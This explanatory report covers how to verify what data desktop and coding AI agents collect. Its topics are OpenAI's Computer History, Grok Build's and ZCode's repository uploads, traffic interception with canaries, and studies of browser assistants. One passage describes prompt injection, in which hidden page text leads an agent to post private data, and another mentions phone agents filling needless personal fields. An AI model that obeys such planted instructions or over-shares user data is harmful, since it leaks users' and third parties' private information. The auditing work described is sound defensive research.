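# Verifying what data a desktop-controlling AI agent collects and transmits

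## What a desktop agent sees and what its vendor promises

A desktop agent is an AI system that operates a computer for a user by reading what is on the machine and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. This requires access that few ordinary programs have. The agent may read an open email, a half-typed message or a list of file names. In most products, a program on the user's machine, the client, sends some of this material to servers run by the vendor, the company that supplies the agent. Vendors publish statements about what they collect, how long they keep it (retention) and whether they train models on it. Users can examine their own machine and its network connection to check these statements, but much of what vendors promise concerns the vendor's servers, which users cannot examine.

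Most desktop agents work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, breaks into five steps. A program sends the model a task. The model returns a list of actions, such as clicking or typing. The program carries them out in order, captures the updated screen and sends the picture back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions. When the model runs on the vendor's servers, each turn uploads a picture of the screen, so a task that takes twenty turns sends about twenty pictures, including whatever else happened to be open. H Company's *Security and privacy*, which covers the desktop agent HoloDesktop CLI, says those pictures can contain documents, chats, account names, file paths, permission dialogs, and any password or key left visible.

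Besides taking screenshots, agents use the accessibility interface, an operating-system service built for screen readers that lets one program read and operate the contents of others. According to *Dear diary*, a review of one such product by the security company Kaspersky, this interface on a Mac exposes window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, the names of buttons the user clicks, and text as the user types it. It does not expose the picture in a video or the contents of a password field masked with dots. Agents can also open files directly, and agents that run commands read whatever those commands print. Some features combine channels. For example, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an "Appshot", which attaches the frontmost Mac window to a chat as a screenshot, along with any text the app makes available.

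In the loop, the agent observes only while it works on a task. Some products also record between tasks to give the agent context about what the user has been doing. OpenAI released two such recorders in 2026. The first, Chronicle, launched in April as an experiment for Pro subscribers on macOS (The Letter Two, *OpenAI's Chronicle Looks a Lot Like Microsoft's Recall*, 2026). It took screenshots, and its documentation, OpenAI's *Chronicle*, states that a background session could process selected frames, text extracted from them, timing information and local file paths, and turn these into written notes called memories.

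On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for macOS. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as recording "interaction events" but no screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input or system audio. The events are clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, plus text from the accessibility interface.

European Pro subscribers can turn the feature on, although reports disagree about this. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) correctly reported on 16 August that it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI opened it to Pro users in all three on 20 August, and its release notes list no further change up to early November. European data protection authorities therefore have a reason to take an interest in it.

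### One observation, from the Mac to the server

A writer at MacStories, a website about Apple products, tried Computer History while drafting an article about it and published one of the resulting files in *Hands-On with Computer History*. During one ten-minute period, the writer worked on a note in the program Obsidian, looked at OpenAI's documentation in Safari and briefly exchanged messages with a colleague, Federico Viticci. The exchange is a useful example to follow because it involves a second person who had no say in the writer's use of Computer History.

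The ChatGPT app registers with macOS to use the accessibility interface, and it logs when the user switches to Messages and what happens there. Kaspersky cites a forensic test in which two hours of normal use produced around 3,500 log events, or about one every two seconds.

The app then writes the events to temporary files in its own storage area on the Mac, which macOS prevents other programs from accessing unless the user gives permission. The files stay there for up to 48 hours.

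At intervals, the app starts what OpenAI calls an ephemeral session of Codex, its coding agent, and sends the events to OpenAI's servers for a model to summarise. The connection uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the standard encryption for internet traffic. The server presents a certificate, a file that links its name to a cryptographic key and is endorsed by an authority the user's computer trusts. The app and the server then agree on a temporary secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send. An eavesdropper can still see which server the app contacts, when, and roughly how much it sends, but not the content. Users who monitor their own machine's traffic also see only encrypted data. To read it, they need an intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts the traffic with the device owner's permission. TLS protection ends at OpenAI's server, where the data has to be readable for the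 model to work on it.

The model's summary comes back to the Mac as a plain text file. The MacStories example was just under 700 words long. It named the note, the documentation page, a screenshot waiting for upload, and Viticci, and included the remark that a Messages conversation was "briefly active during the writing session." The app makes a file like this every ten minutes. Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline*, notes that the command-line version of Codex reads the same folder, so turning the feature on in the desktop app also turns it on there. The files are not encrypted, other programs running under the same user account can read them, and they stay until the user deletes them. OpenAI says it does not keep the events sent to its server after processing them, unless the law requires it, and does not train on them.

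That would be the end of the path if nobody ever used the memory. But the purpose of the memory is to inform later chats. When the MacStories writer asked Codex about the conversation with Viticci, the relevant notes travelled to OpenAI a second time, as part of the question. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, who gives the fullest account of OpenAI's documentation, reports that interaction events may go along with them. (Vaughan has only the summaries making this second trip. Tarre's version stays closer to OpenAI's terms and is the safer one to assume.)

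OpenAI's ordinary rules for chats apply to this second transmission. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and removes it within 30 days after that, according to its *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, with exceptions for legal and security obligations and for de-identified content. It may also train on the content of individual ChatGPT and Codex users unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The fact that the writer messaged Viticci therefore reaches OpenAI twice, and the stricter promises cover only the first transmission.

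### The promise, taken apart

OpenAI's statements about Computer History contain at least six separate claims, and the evidence for them is in different places.

| Claim | Where evidence could exist | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer History takes no screenshots | Permissions and files on the Mac; outgoing traffic | The user or an outside tester |
| It leaves out private browsing | Event files and memory files on the Mac; outgoing traffic | The user or an outside tester |
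| The app deletes event files within 48 hours | The Mac's disk | The user or an outside tester |
| OpenAI's servers process the events | Outgoing traffic, once decrypted | The user or an outside tester |
| OpenAI does not keep the events afterwards, unless the law requires it | OpenAI's storage, logs and backups | OpenAI, or an auditor, regulator or court with access |
| OpenAI does not train on the events | OpenAI's training data and the records of how staff assembled it | OpenAI, or an auditor, regulator or court with access |

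The screenshot claim has unusually good evidence, at least on some machines. macOS does not let a program capture other programs' windows until the user grants it Screen Recording permission, and Tarre reports that Computer History does not need that permission. If the user has never granted it to ChatGPT, macOS blocks such captures, and the user need not rely on OpenAI's word. But the Computer Use plugin for the same desktop app, which lets ChatGPT click and type in other programs, does need Screen Recording. On a Mac with both features, the permission list shows that ChatGPT may capture the screen but not which feature does so. A tester then has to examine files and network traffic.

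To test the claim that the client skips private browsing, a tester can display a canary, a unique fake string, in a private window and then search for it in the event files, the memory files and the decrypted traffic. Finding the string disproves the claim, but a negative result covers only the browser and app version tested. The client has to recognise a window as private before it can skip it, so success with Safari is weak evidence about a less common browser.

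The 48-hour limit is easy to check, but the exact wording of such limits matters. In the Chronicle documentation, OpenAI wrote that captures older than six hours "will be deleted while Chronicle is running". That wording doesn't cover captures left behind when the user quits the program, so a careful tester of Computer History would close the app and look again two days later. The 48-hour limit also applies only to the raw events, and the readable diary made from them has no expiry date.

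OpenAI admits that its servers process the events. This is the easiest claim in the table to confirm, since one decrypted upload is enough. It is also the claim most likely to surprise a user who has heard that Computer History stores its files locally. The files are stored locally, but only after OpenAI's servers have processed the material and sent it back.

The last two claims concern what happens inside OpenAI, so inspecting the Mac can't verify them. An upload looks the same whether the server discards it a second later or keeps it for ten years. The legal exception makes verification even harder for an outsider, because OpenAI could keep the events under a court order without breaking its promise, and the user might never find out. If a later model reproduced a canary that had appeared only in the event files, that would be strong evidence against the claim about training. But a model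 can train on a string and never repeat it, so not finding the canary would prove little. Reliable evidence has to come from an audit, legal compulsion, or remote attestation, in which a server's processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded.

### Anthropic and H Company

Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, which covers only commercial customers, says that the company collects screenshots, the user's inputs and the model's outputs, but no "additional data from users' computer interface". By default, Anthropic deletes the screenshots from its servers within 30 days, and it says it keeps them that long to enforce its usage policy. It does not train on commercial customers' material unless they opt in or report the material to Anthropic. Anthropic discloses more retention than OpenAI does in its statement on Computer History, but neither company's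 promise is easier to check, because outsiders cannot see whether data is deleted from a server, either immediately or within 30 days.

H Company says the data it receives depends on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the company receives the task text, instructions, any context the user provided, the history of actions and the visual observations the model needs. It does not receive the run's local diagnostic files, local logs, or files outside the task. When the user runs the model on the same machine as the agent, H Company receives "nothing for model inference". If the user connects the agent to another server they control, that server receives the data instead. How long H Company keeps hosted requests depends on its API terms and each customer's contract.

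H Company's statement is the most testable of the three because its local mode does not rely on the company's server. If task text or a screenshot is sent to H Company during a local run, the statement is false, and a user can watch for that. A cautious user can also disconnect the machine from the network. However, the phrase "for model inference" narrows the promise. It would still allow telemetry, which is data a program sends its maker about its own use beyond what the task needs. H Company separately says that the CLI does not upload its local diagnostic files, but that is not a promise that the program never contacts the company.

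### When the agent itself gives data away

None of these statements covers what an agent does with data during a task. The MacStories writer asked Codex to send the draft to Viticci, and Codex found the file and put it in the right Messages thread. If it had picked the wrong thread, the wrong person would have received the draft, and OpenAI's claims about collection, retention and training would all still have been true. To address this risk, OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin asks the user by default to approve the text and recipients before it sends anything.

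An attacker can deliberately cause the same result through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent may follow them when it reads the content, for instance by posting private text somewhere. OpenAI warns that Computer History raises this risk, because text from any website the user visits can end up in the agent's memory.

Someone examining traffic has to distinguish between two kinds of disclosure. Data that goes to the vendor's servers by design is collection, and the vendor's statements apply to it. A file that the agent sends to the wrong person is the result of an error or an attack, and the right remedies are approval prompts and better models. Verifying a privacy promise covers only collection, so a product can pass every test while its agent still sends other people's confidential information to the wrong person.

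### Why a denial is harder to confirm than an admission

A tester can confirm the claim "We collect X" by capturing a single upload that contains X. The claim "We do not collect X" covers every session, on every machine, in every version of the software, so a tester can refute it with one counterexample but can't prove it with any number of sessions in which X is not sent.

A run of clean sessions puts a rough upper bound on how often a client sends forbidden screenshots. Suppose it sends one in some fraction *p* of sessions, at random. The chance that *n* sessions in a row all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So 300 clean sessions rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about 1 percent. They are very weak evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand, which would still produce a lot of screenshots across a million users.

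The calculation also assumes that the tester's sessions resemble everyone else's, but they may not. Vendors can change what an installed client does with a server-side flag, a setting on their own servers that takes effect without an update. A flag can apply only to some accounts, countries or weeks, so a tester whose account never had it could run ten thousand sessions and find nothing. A denial is more reliable when something makes the denied behaviour impossible, as the missing Screen Recording permission does, because the tester then doesn't have to generalise from a sample.

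Even without flags, a test result applies only to the exact software the tester ran, so readers need to know whether their own copy is the same. They can check with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a tester publishes the client's hash, anyone can compute the hash of their own copy and compare the two.

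A digital signature also lets users check where a file came from. The vendor publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. It signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can then check that the file is exactly the one the key's holder signed. macOS uses these signatures to check that an app comes from the developer it names. A valid signature on the ChatGPT app shows that OpenAI released it, but isn't evidence that the app behaves as OpenAI describes. Similarly, signing a privacy policy would make it harder for the vendor to disown but no more likely to be true.

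## Intercepting an agent's network traffic

Many of a vendor's promises about data collection concern data that leaves the user's computer, and the computer's owner can read that data as it is sent. In July 2026, a researcher used a free intercepting proxy and found that Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, was copying entire software projects to cloud storage. The copies included a file the researcher had told the agent not to open.

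### Reading encrypted traffic on one's own machine

An auditor who owns the computer can add a certificate authority to those it trusts. A common interception tool, mitmproxy, creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs. The auditor marks that authority as trusted and routes the agent's traffic through the proxy.

When the client tries to connect to the vendor's server, the proxy creates and signs a certificate in that server's name and presents it to the client. The client trusts the signature, so it sends its data. The proxy decrypts the data, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it to the real server over a second TLS connection. Replies return by the same route.

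For every request, the auditor's log can hold the server's name, the path (the address of a particular service on that server), the request's size and full contents, and the server's status code. A code of 200 means the server accepted the request. Without a status code, the log shows only that the client tried to send something.

If a machine trusts a proxy's certificate authority, whoever holds the authority's key can impersonate any website to that machine. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* describes a setup in which only the process running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trusts the proxy, and the rest of the system is unaffected.

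The auditor also has to make sure all traffic passes through the proxy. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Chaser Systems intercepted traffic from seven coding agents between July and September 2025 and found that some components ignored the computer's proxy settings. The testers therefore put each agent in a sandbox whose only route to the internet ran through the proxy. An auditor who relies on the settings alone can end up with a log that looks complete but omits traffic from components that ignore them.

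### Canaries, control runs and byte counts

Decrypted traffic is bulky. Most of Claude Code's requests in the Chaser Systems runs were 200 to 300 KB, because each one repeated the whole conversation so far along with a long list of tools. Auditors therefore plant canaries, which are unique strings, and search the traffic for them. If each file contains a different string, a match shows which file was sent. To find canaries in compressed archives or screenshots, the auditor has to unpack the archives and read the text in the images.

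Finding a canary from a file the agent was working on proves little, since a model on a server can't use a file without receiving it. The auditor also needs a control run with a task that requires no files. Any file content sent during that run was sent for some reason other than the task.

Further runs change one setting at a time. Chaser Systems tested most products with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on but its servers blocked. When its telemetry server was blocked, Google's Gemini CLI made over a hundred more telemetry requests than before and tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry data, presumably because it kept retrying. Blocked runs can therefore greatly overstate how much telemetry a product normally sends.

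The last comparison is between the bytes the client sent and the bytes the task needed. Traffic to the model gives a usable estimate of what the task needed, because everything the model read had to be sent to it. A large upload to any other address needs an explanation, though there may be a legitimate one. For example, the coding tool Cursor indexes a user's code to make it searchable. According to Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, a comparison of vendors' documentation, Cursor discloses that it uploads the code in chunks, computes numerical summaries called embeddings from it, and discards the text. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Cursor computes the embeddings on the user's machine and sends only those. A traffic capture could show which account is right.

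### What Grok Build sent

Grok Build is a command-line tool that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands, while its model runs on xAI's servers. Developers usually keep such projects in repositories, folders where the program Git stores past versions of every tracked file alongside the current ones. If someone saved a password in a repository by mistake and deleted it a year ago, the password is still in the history.

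The pseudonymous researcher cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of xAI's Grok Build CLI on a Mac, using a consumer login and projects containing fake secrets. The client did not use certificate pinning (refusing every certificate except those its maker chose), so the proxy could read its traffic. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) reports that this traffic used two channels.

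When Grok Build opened a file, it sent the contents unaltered to the model over one channel. One 48,070-byte request contained the fake access key and fake database password from a secrets file, word for word. cereblab concedes that every cloud coding agent has to send code to its server, and objects only that the client did not mask the secrets. In the control run, with the prompt "Reply exactly OK, do not read any files", the canary from the unopened file did not appear in the model's traffic.

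Anyone who stopped testing there would have cleared the product, but the client was also uploading to a second address, used for storage. cereblab could not at first unpack the data sent there, so the researcher measured its volume instead, using a repository of about 12 GB of random data. Random data does not compress, so the size of an upload reflects how much of the repository it contains.

During that session the model received five requests totalling 196,705 bytes, or about 192 KB. The storage address received 73 pieces of about 75 MB each and nine smaller ones, 5.10 GiB in all, and more were still being sent when cereblab stopped the run. The ratio between the two totals is about 27,800. (Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* gives 26,000, which is what the rounded figures produce.) The ratio made headlines, but it mostly reflects cereblab's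 choice of a huge repository and would have been small for a small project. Two other observations from the same tests are more informative. The volume grew with the size of the repository, from 64 MB to 12 GB. The uploads also continued after the account had used up its free quota and the model had begun refusing requests, so they can't have been helping the model answer.

The size of an upload does not reveal its contents, so cereblab ran another test on a real project, with a canary in one file and an instruction to open no files. The client uploaded 152,102 bytes, which the storage address accepted. The upload was a Git bundle, a single file that contains a repository and its history. Cloning the captured bundle with Git restored a working project with 47 files and four saved versions, including the canary. A test on a second, unrelated project with its own canary gave the same result.

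cereblab had turned off the setting called "Improve the model" before the first of these bundle uploads, and it changed nothing. The settings that the client fetched from xAI's server still had uploading switched on. The label is accurate in its way, since the setting governs training and doesn't mention transmission. But a user who wanted to keep code private could easily have taken it for the right control. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* adds that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. One captured bundle is enough to refute a claim like that.

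Others found the same behaviour using other methods. The security company Cantina, in *Every agent will have a grok build moment*, analysed the official program and ran it with all the agent's tools disabled, so that the model could not read files or run commands. A background collector running alongside the agent still uploaded the repository. A commenter on cereblab's page, wetlink, had a copy of the program with the same hash. The program's local logs recorded 339 archives queued for upload from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was a user's entire home directory.

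Grok Build was unusual in sending a repository bundle. When cereblab tested competing tools, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex sent one, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage quota cut off its run on a realistic task, so the evidence for Gemini is weaker. All of these tools still send the files they open.

### What the researcher did not prove, and one wrong turn

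cereblab published a list of open points with the findings. The captures establish that data left the machine and that xAI's storage service accepted it. They do not show that xAI trained a model on it. The planted secrets file was one that Git tracked, so the test did not cover files that developers tell Git to ignore. The fake secrets did not look like real access keys, so a filter for realistic keys might exist. cereblab had read only the installation script and the quick-start guide, and allowed that xAI might describe the upload somewhere else. The logs of the smaller size tests were lost, and the 12 GB run never finished.

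wetlink found that a line in a local configuration file blocked the repository upload, even when wetlink forced uploading on by other means. The researcher had not ruled out such a setting. wetlink at first reported that two other settings, for a related upload, had no effect. That was wrong because the test machine already had values set that overrode them, and wetlink posted a correction.

cereblab made a more instructive mistake. The first version of the analysis concluded that the large archives failed to upload and that the client deleted them locally. It rested on nettop, a Mac tool that counts network traffic by process, which showed the Grok process sending less than 1 MB. But a separate process handled the uploads, and some of the data went straight to Google's storage addresses without touching the xAI server that cereblab was watching. The proxy log overturned the conclusion. (The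 client's upload folder was no help either, since it emptied whether an upload succeeded or the client gave up.) A byte count for one process or one server can support an accusation. It's poor evidence of innocence unless the auditor knows every process and address involved.

### How xAI stopped the uploads

On 13 July, a day after publication, cereblab ran the same version, 0.2.93, six more times, and it sent nothing to the storage address. The Hacker News reports that xAI's server had begun to return a new setting, `disable_codebase_upload: true`, which turned off uploads in the client. The developer Peter Dedene saw the same setting on another account. Gergely reports that Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, had been tracking the uploads and saw them stop in the same way. Cantina says xAI changed the setting for all users at once.

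A server-side flag is a fast remedy and also protects people who never install updates, but it's reversible. A separate analysis of version 0.2.99, cited by The Hacker News, found the upload code still in the program, so xAI could have switched it back on without an update. Checking that one's own copy has the same hash as the tested one therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way. Two identical copies of Grok Build behaved differently on 12 and 13 July. A test report is more useful if it gives the date and the settings the server returned, as cereblab's did.

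xAI replied on the social network X rather than in a security notice. It said that it never keeps code from business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, and that other users could type `/privacy` to turn off retention and delete data already synced. cereblab tested the command through the proxy. It changed a retention setting on the user's account and, in the researcher's words as Arize quotes them, "does not change what leaves your machine."

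Arize also reports that records of users' sessions kept uploading in full after the `/privacy` command. This is hard to reconcile with the six clean runs on 13 July, unless the two tests used different server settings or the records were sent by a route other than the storage address. Either way, users who ran `/privacy` still had to rely on xAI's word about what it kept.

xAI also promised to delete everything it had collected, and on 15 July it published the client's source code. The announcement, which Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reproduces in part, states: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Cantina writes that the opt-outs worked, and that its own observations fit xAI's account. If "data upload" means the "Improve the model" setting, cereblab's capture contradicts them both. They may mean a different opt-out. Neither names the control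 precisely enough to tell, which is a poor basis for reassuring people who had turned off the setting they could see.

xAI has not explained why the client took whole repositories by default. The nearest thing to a reason is Musk's remark, which Gergely quotes, that keeping some data helps with debugging. That might account for a record of what the agent did, but hardly for years of project history.

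### ZCode: an archive its owner could not open

In September 2026 developers found similar uploads in ZCode, a desktop coding app from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In *Inside ZCode*, ferstar (2026) describes finding the problem by chance while freeing up disk space. ZCode's folder held a 313 MB encrypted archive of a commercial project, waiting to be uploaded to Alibaba's cloud storage, with a record of 564 failed attempts to send it. That archive evidently never arrived, but *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (Stan, 2026) reports that a smaller file had already been uploaded. Another blogger, Feng Ruohang, reported seeing at least three uploads.

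ferstar worked mostly from files on the disk and from the client's code, and this case shows why a proxy might not have been enough. Before sending an archive, ZCode encrypted it with a fresh key, then encrypted that key with a public key supplied by Z.ai's server. Only the matching private key, which stays with Z.ai, can undo this. An intercepting proxy removes the TLS layer and finds another layer of encryption beneath it, which neither the user nor the ZCode client can open. The auditor learns the destination and the size.

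However, ZCode had left an unencrypted list of the archive's contents on the disk. One list covered 42,411 files, and most of the volume was Git data. Only the server can use the decryption key, so Z.ai could read whatever arrived. ferstar argues that the key's only purpose is to let the server read the code, which slightly overstates the case, since encrypting an archive also keeps the storage provider from reading it.

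*智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that switching off the settings for "experience optimisation" and repository snapshots did not stop ZCode from uploading code.

Z.ai apologised on 18 September. In its statement, reported in 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), the company blamed an indexing feature that was on by default in the period after launch. Generating a project wiki in the cloud could trigger an upload, and the company said it destroyed the data immediately afterwards and had fixed the problem. Taiyuan Chengming Technology, which used ZCode, says it detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. The apology came later that day, so Z.ai could have fixed the problem in between.

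According to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026), ZCode 3.14.0 removed the wiki feature and the code for uploading snapshots. Zhipu said one outside body had found the storage area empty and another had confirmed its deletion, but the full reports are not public. Neither check would show whether anyone had read the data earlier.

### No published capture of a screen or keystroke recorder

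Grok Build and ZCode took files. Nobody appears to have published a comparable traffic capture for the features that record what a person sees and types. These features include OpenAI's Chronicle and Computer History, and Windows Recall, which takes regular snapshots of the screen that users can search later.

Recall would be the simplest to test because Microsoft's claim about it is a flat denial. *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that the feature uses no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots and does not share them with Microsoft or anyone else. A single upload containing a canary that appeared only on the screen would be strong evidence against this claim.

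OpenAI admits that its recorders send material to its servers, so capturing the traffic would mostly add detail. For Chronicle, it would have shown which screenshots the company meant by "selected" frames. For Computer History, it could settle the disagreement between Vaughan and Tarre over whether raw events accompany the summaries when a user later asks about them. A tester could plant a canary that appears in the raw events but not in the summary, ask a question that draws on the memory, and search the request for the canary.

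Computer History sends its events every ten minutes without a prompt from the user, so the proxy in such a test would have to run through long periods of ordinary use. Its log would then also record everything else the tester did in that time.

### What a clean capture leaves open

A capture without a canary has several possible explanations, and good behaviour is only one of them.

Certificate pinning can prevent an auditor from reading traffic through a proxy. A client that pins its certificates rejects the proxy's certificate, and the connection fails. Vendors have a sound reason to use pinning, because it protects users from anyone who has installed a false certificate authority on their machines. But it can also mislead an auditor. If a client pins only its telemetry connection, the telemetry fails under the proxy while the rest of the program works. The decrypted log then shows no telemetry,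 although the client sends it whenever no proxy is present. An auditor should therefore report failed connections as unread, not as evidence that nothing was sent.

With a second layer of encryption, as in ZCode, the upload still succeeds, and the auditor can see its size but not its contents. They can therefore ask why a request for a one-line answer needed a 300 MB upload. Size doesn't help with small payloads, because a few hundred encrypted bytes could be a crash report or the last paragraph the user typed.

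A short test can miss uploads that happen only occasionally. If a client uploads extra data in 1 percent of sessions, a tester who stops at 100 sessions has about a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of missing it. Ruling out such a client with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 clean sessions.

The figure of 300 rests on three assumptions:

- Each session has the same 1 percent chance, independently of the others. If uploads depend on a trigger, such as generating a wiki in ZCode, a tester who never touches the trigger can run thousands of sessions and see none.
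- The tester recognises an upload whenever one occurs. If encryption or an unwatched process hides half of them, the visible rate falls to 0.5 percent, and the tester needs about 600 sessions.
- The tester's account is like everyone else's. If the vendor has turned the upload on for 1 percent of accounts, and it runs in all of their sessions, a tester with one account has a 99 percent chance of missing it however many sessions follow. Spreading the sessions over ten accounts lowers that only to about 90 percent.

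Server-side flags make the last assumption the least safe, and few testers have hundreds of accounts. Grok Build's repository uploads were easy to detect because they happened by default on ordinary consumer accounts.

Even a complete capture of network traffic cannot show how a vendor uses data after receiving it, or how long the vendor keeps it. When Chaser Systems turned on the option to let OpenAI train on Codex sessions, the traffic did not change, as expected if the setting controls only what OpenAI does with data it already has. To investigate retention, Cantina checked whether xAI's storage service still recognised the names of uploaded archives. It recognised some about two hours after xAI announced that it was deleting them. This did not show that deletion had failed, because Cantina could not retrieve any contents and a service may still list a file that has been deleted. Even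 if every name had disappeared, copies could have remained in backups.

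## Testing many products against their privacy policies

The Grok Build captures came from one researcher testing one version of one tool. To compare products, or to recheck one after an update, testers need a procedure that gives comparable results. Several research groups have published such procedures since 2025. Most tested browser extensions and chatbots, which are easier to run in bulk than agents that control a whole desktop, but their methods also apply to desktop agents.

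### Making a test repeatable

The tester first writes a script so that every product performs the same task on the same pages. Otherwise, differences in traffic may only reflect differences in use. Agents are also harder to test because ordinary apps don't reveal what an agent typed into which field. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) avoided this problem by using mock apps. Across 300 tasks in ten apps, the five models' most persistent failure was filling in optional personal fields that the task didn't need.

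A new synthetic account for each run keeps one test from influencing the next, and its invented details also serve as canaries. Some tests need real accounts, however, because an invented person has no medical records on a hospital's website, for example.

The tester then has to recognise personal data in the captured traffic. A plain-text search can miss it, because programs often send an email address as a hash. An advertising company can still match that hash to a person by hashing the addresses it already holds. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Wang therefore searched for each identifying string in more than a dozen encodings and hashes.

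Finally, the tester classifies each recipient as the vendor or a third party, which can decide the result. When the product is Gemini, Jazlan and Wang treat Google as the platform itself, while researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, still count Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties. A request from Gemini to those services is therefore a third-party disclosure in one study but not in the other, so readers need to know which company received the data, not just how the study labelled it.

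### Ten browser assistants

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular AI assistants for the Chrome browser. These extensions appear beside a web page, summarise it and answer questions about it. Because they can read whatever the browser displays, they are a fair stand-in for a desktop agent confined to one program.

The researchers tested ten assistants on 20 websites, for a total of 200 runs. For each run, they started a new intercepting proxy and a new browser profile, installed one assistant and signed in, with a fresh account where the vendor allowed it. Ten of the sites were public, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten were private, such as Gmail and a university health portal. On each site, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked it a question about the page. They used their own accounts on the private sites, so their captures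 contained their own medical records.

None of the assistants monitored scrolling or clicking in the background. They collected data when the user invoked them, although two also started automatically whenever the user ran a web search. When invoked, Harpa sent the full page to its server on all 20 sites. Merlin was the only assistant that also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number entered on the US tax authority's refund page. It also sent users' questions word for word to Google Analytics.

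Much of this collection is what the user asked for, since a product can't summarise a page without reading it. The form entries and the copies to Google are harder to justify. Two competitors show that vendors had other options. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and its server fetched the page. Because that server can't log in as the user, it never received the private version of the page and couldn't summarise it. Wiseone asked for permission on each new site.

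Harpa's page in the Chrome Web Store said "we do not collect or sell userdata", but the captures contradict this. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and generally not the maker of an extension that a patient chose to install. The collection of health records therefore isn't necessarily a HIPAA violation, although Vekaria and colleagues call it a clear one. A capture can show that a record left the browser, but whether this was illegal depends on who received it and under what arrangement.

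The same study also tested what the assistants remember, which is relevant to promises about retention. For each of five facts, the researchers revealed the fact, asked a question about it, and repeated the question in a new browser tab. For example, after revealing that they lived in Beverly Hills, they asked, "Do I live in Southern California?" As a control, they asked the questions without revealing anything first.

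After the facts had come up in searches, four assistants answered yes to all five questions. In another version of the test, the researchers only visited web pages that hinted at the facts. Monica and Sider then said yes to the questions about age and interests, which Vekaria and colleagues read as profiling. But both assistants had also said yes to those two questions in the control run, so the simpler explanation is that they tend to say yes to them. Even if an assistant does remember a fact, that doesn't prove that a server kept the data. Harpa, for example, stored the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent it again with every new question.

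The researchers tested specific versions, such as Merlin 7.3.2 and Harpa 9.6.2. The vendors have since had more than a year to change their products, and Chrome updates extensions automatically, so the results may not describe the current versions. A good result for one product also may not apply to another from the same company. Perplexity's extension was the most private of the ten, but a year later the IMDEA researchers found that its Android app sent users' typed text to an outside firm.

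### Nine chatbots and their trackers

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, the IMDEA study by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The team tested all nine on the web and, on a phone, the eight that have Android apps. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, the researchers worked in Spain in May 2026 and asked the chatbots health questions. They varied the answer to the cookie banner (ignore, reject or accept), the type of account (guest, free or paid) and whether the user shared the conversation.

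The researchers analysed each combination only once because pilot runs had behaved consistently. One analysis is enough to prove that a service disclosed data, but not to establish that it never does.

Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, and the data went to 44 outside organisations in total, which is ordinary for commercial websites. More seriously, six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent out something derived from the conversation itself. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that five websites sent the conversation's web address, and that Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent its title. When a user shared a Grok chat, the page sent trackers a screenshot and the latest prompt. Perplexity's Android app sent typed text to Wingify, a testing service. The data often came with a cookie or hashed email address that let the recipient connect it to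 a person.

These companies may have sent summaries of medical questions to advertisers unintentionally, though the result for users is the same. Analytics scripts routinely record the title and address of each page a visitor opens, which is fairly harmless on a shopping site. But a chatbot summarises the conversation in the page title, so the script collects that summary. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a separate study of chatbot websites, traced many leaks to this kind of generic collection.

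A leaked address is more serious if it opens the conversation. ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, objected to the team's first report, published in May, because only Grok's links and some of Perplexity's could give an outsider access to the content. This is a fair criticism of how the report presented ChatGPT and Claude, but it doesn't apply to Grok, whose links anyone could open by default. The later finding about Grok's screenshots and prompts doesn't depend on links.

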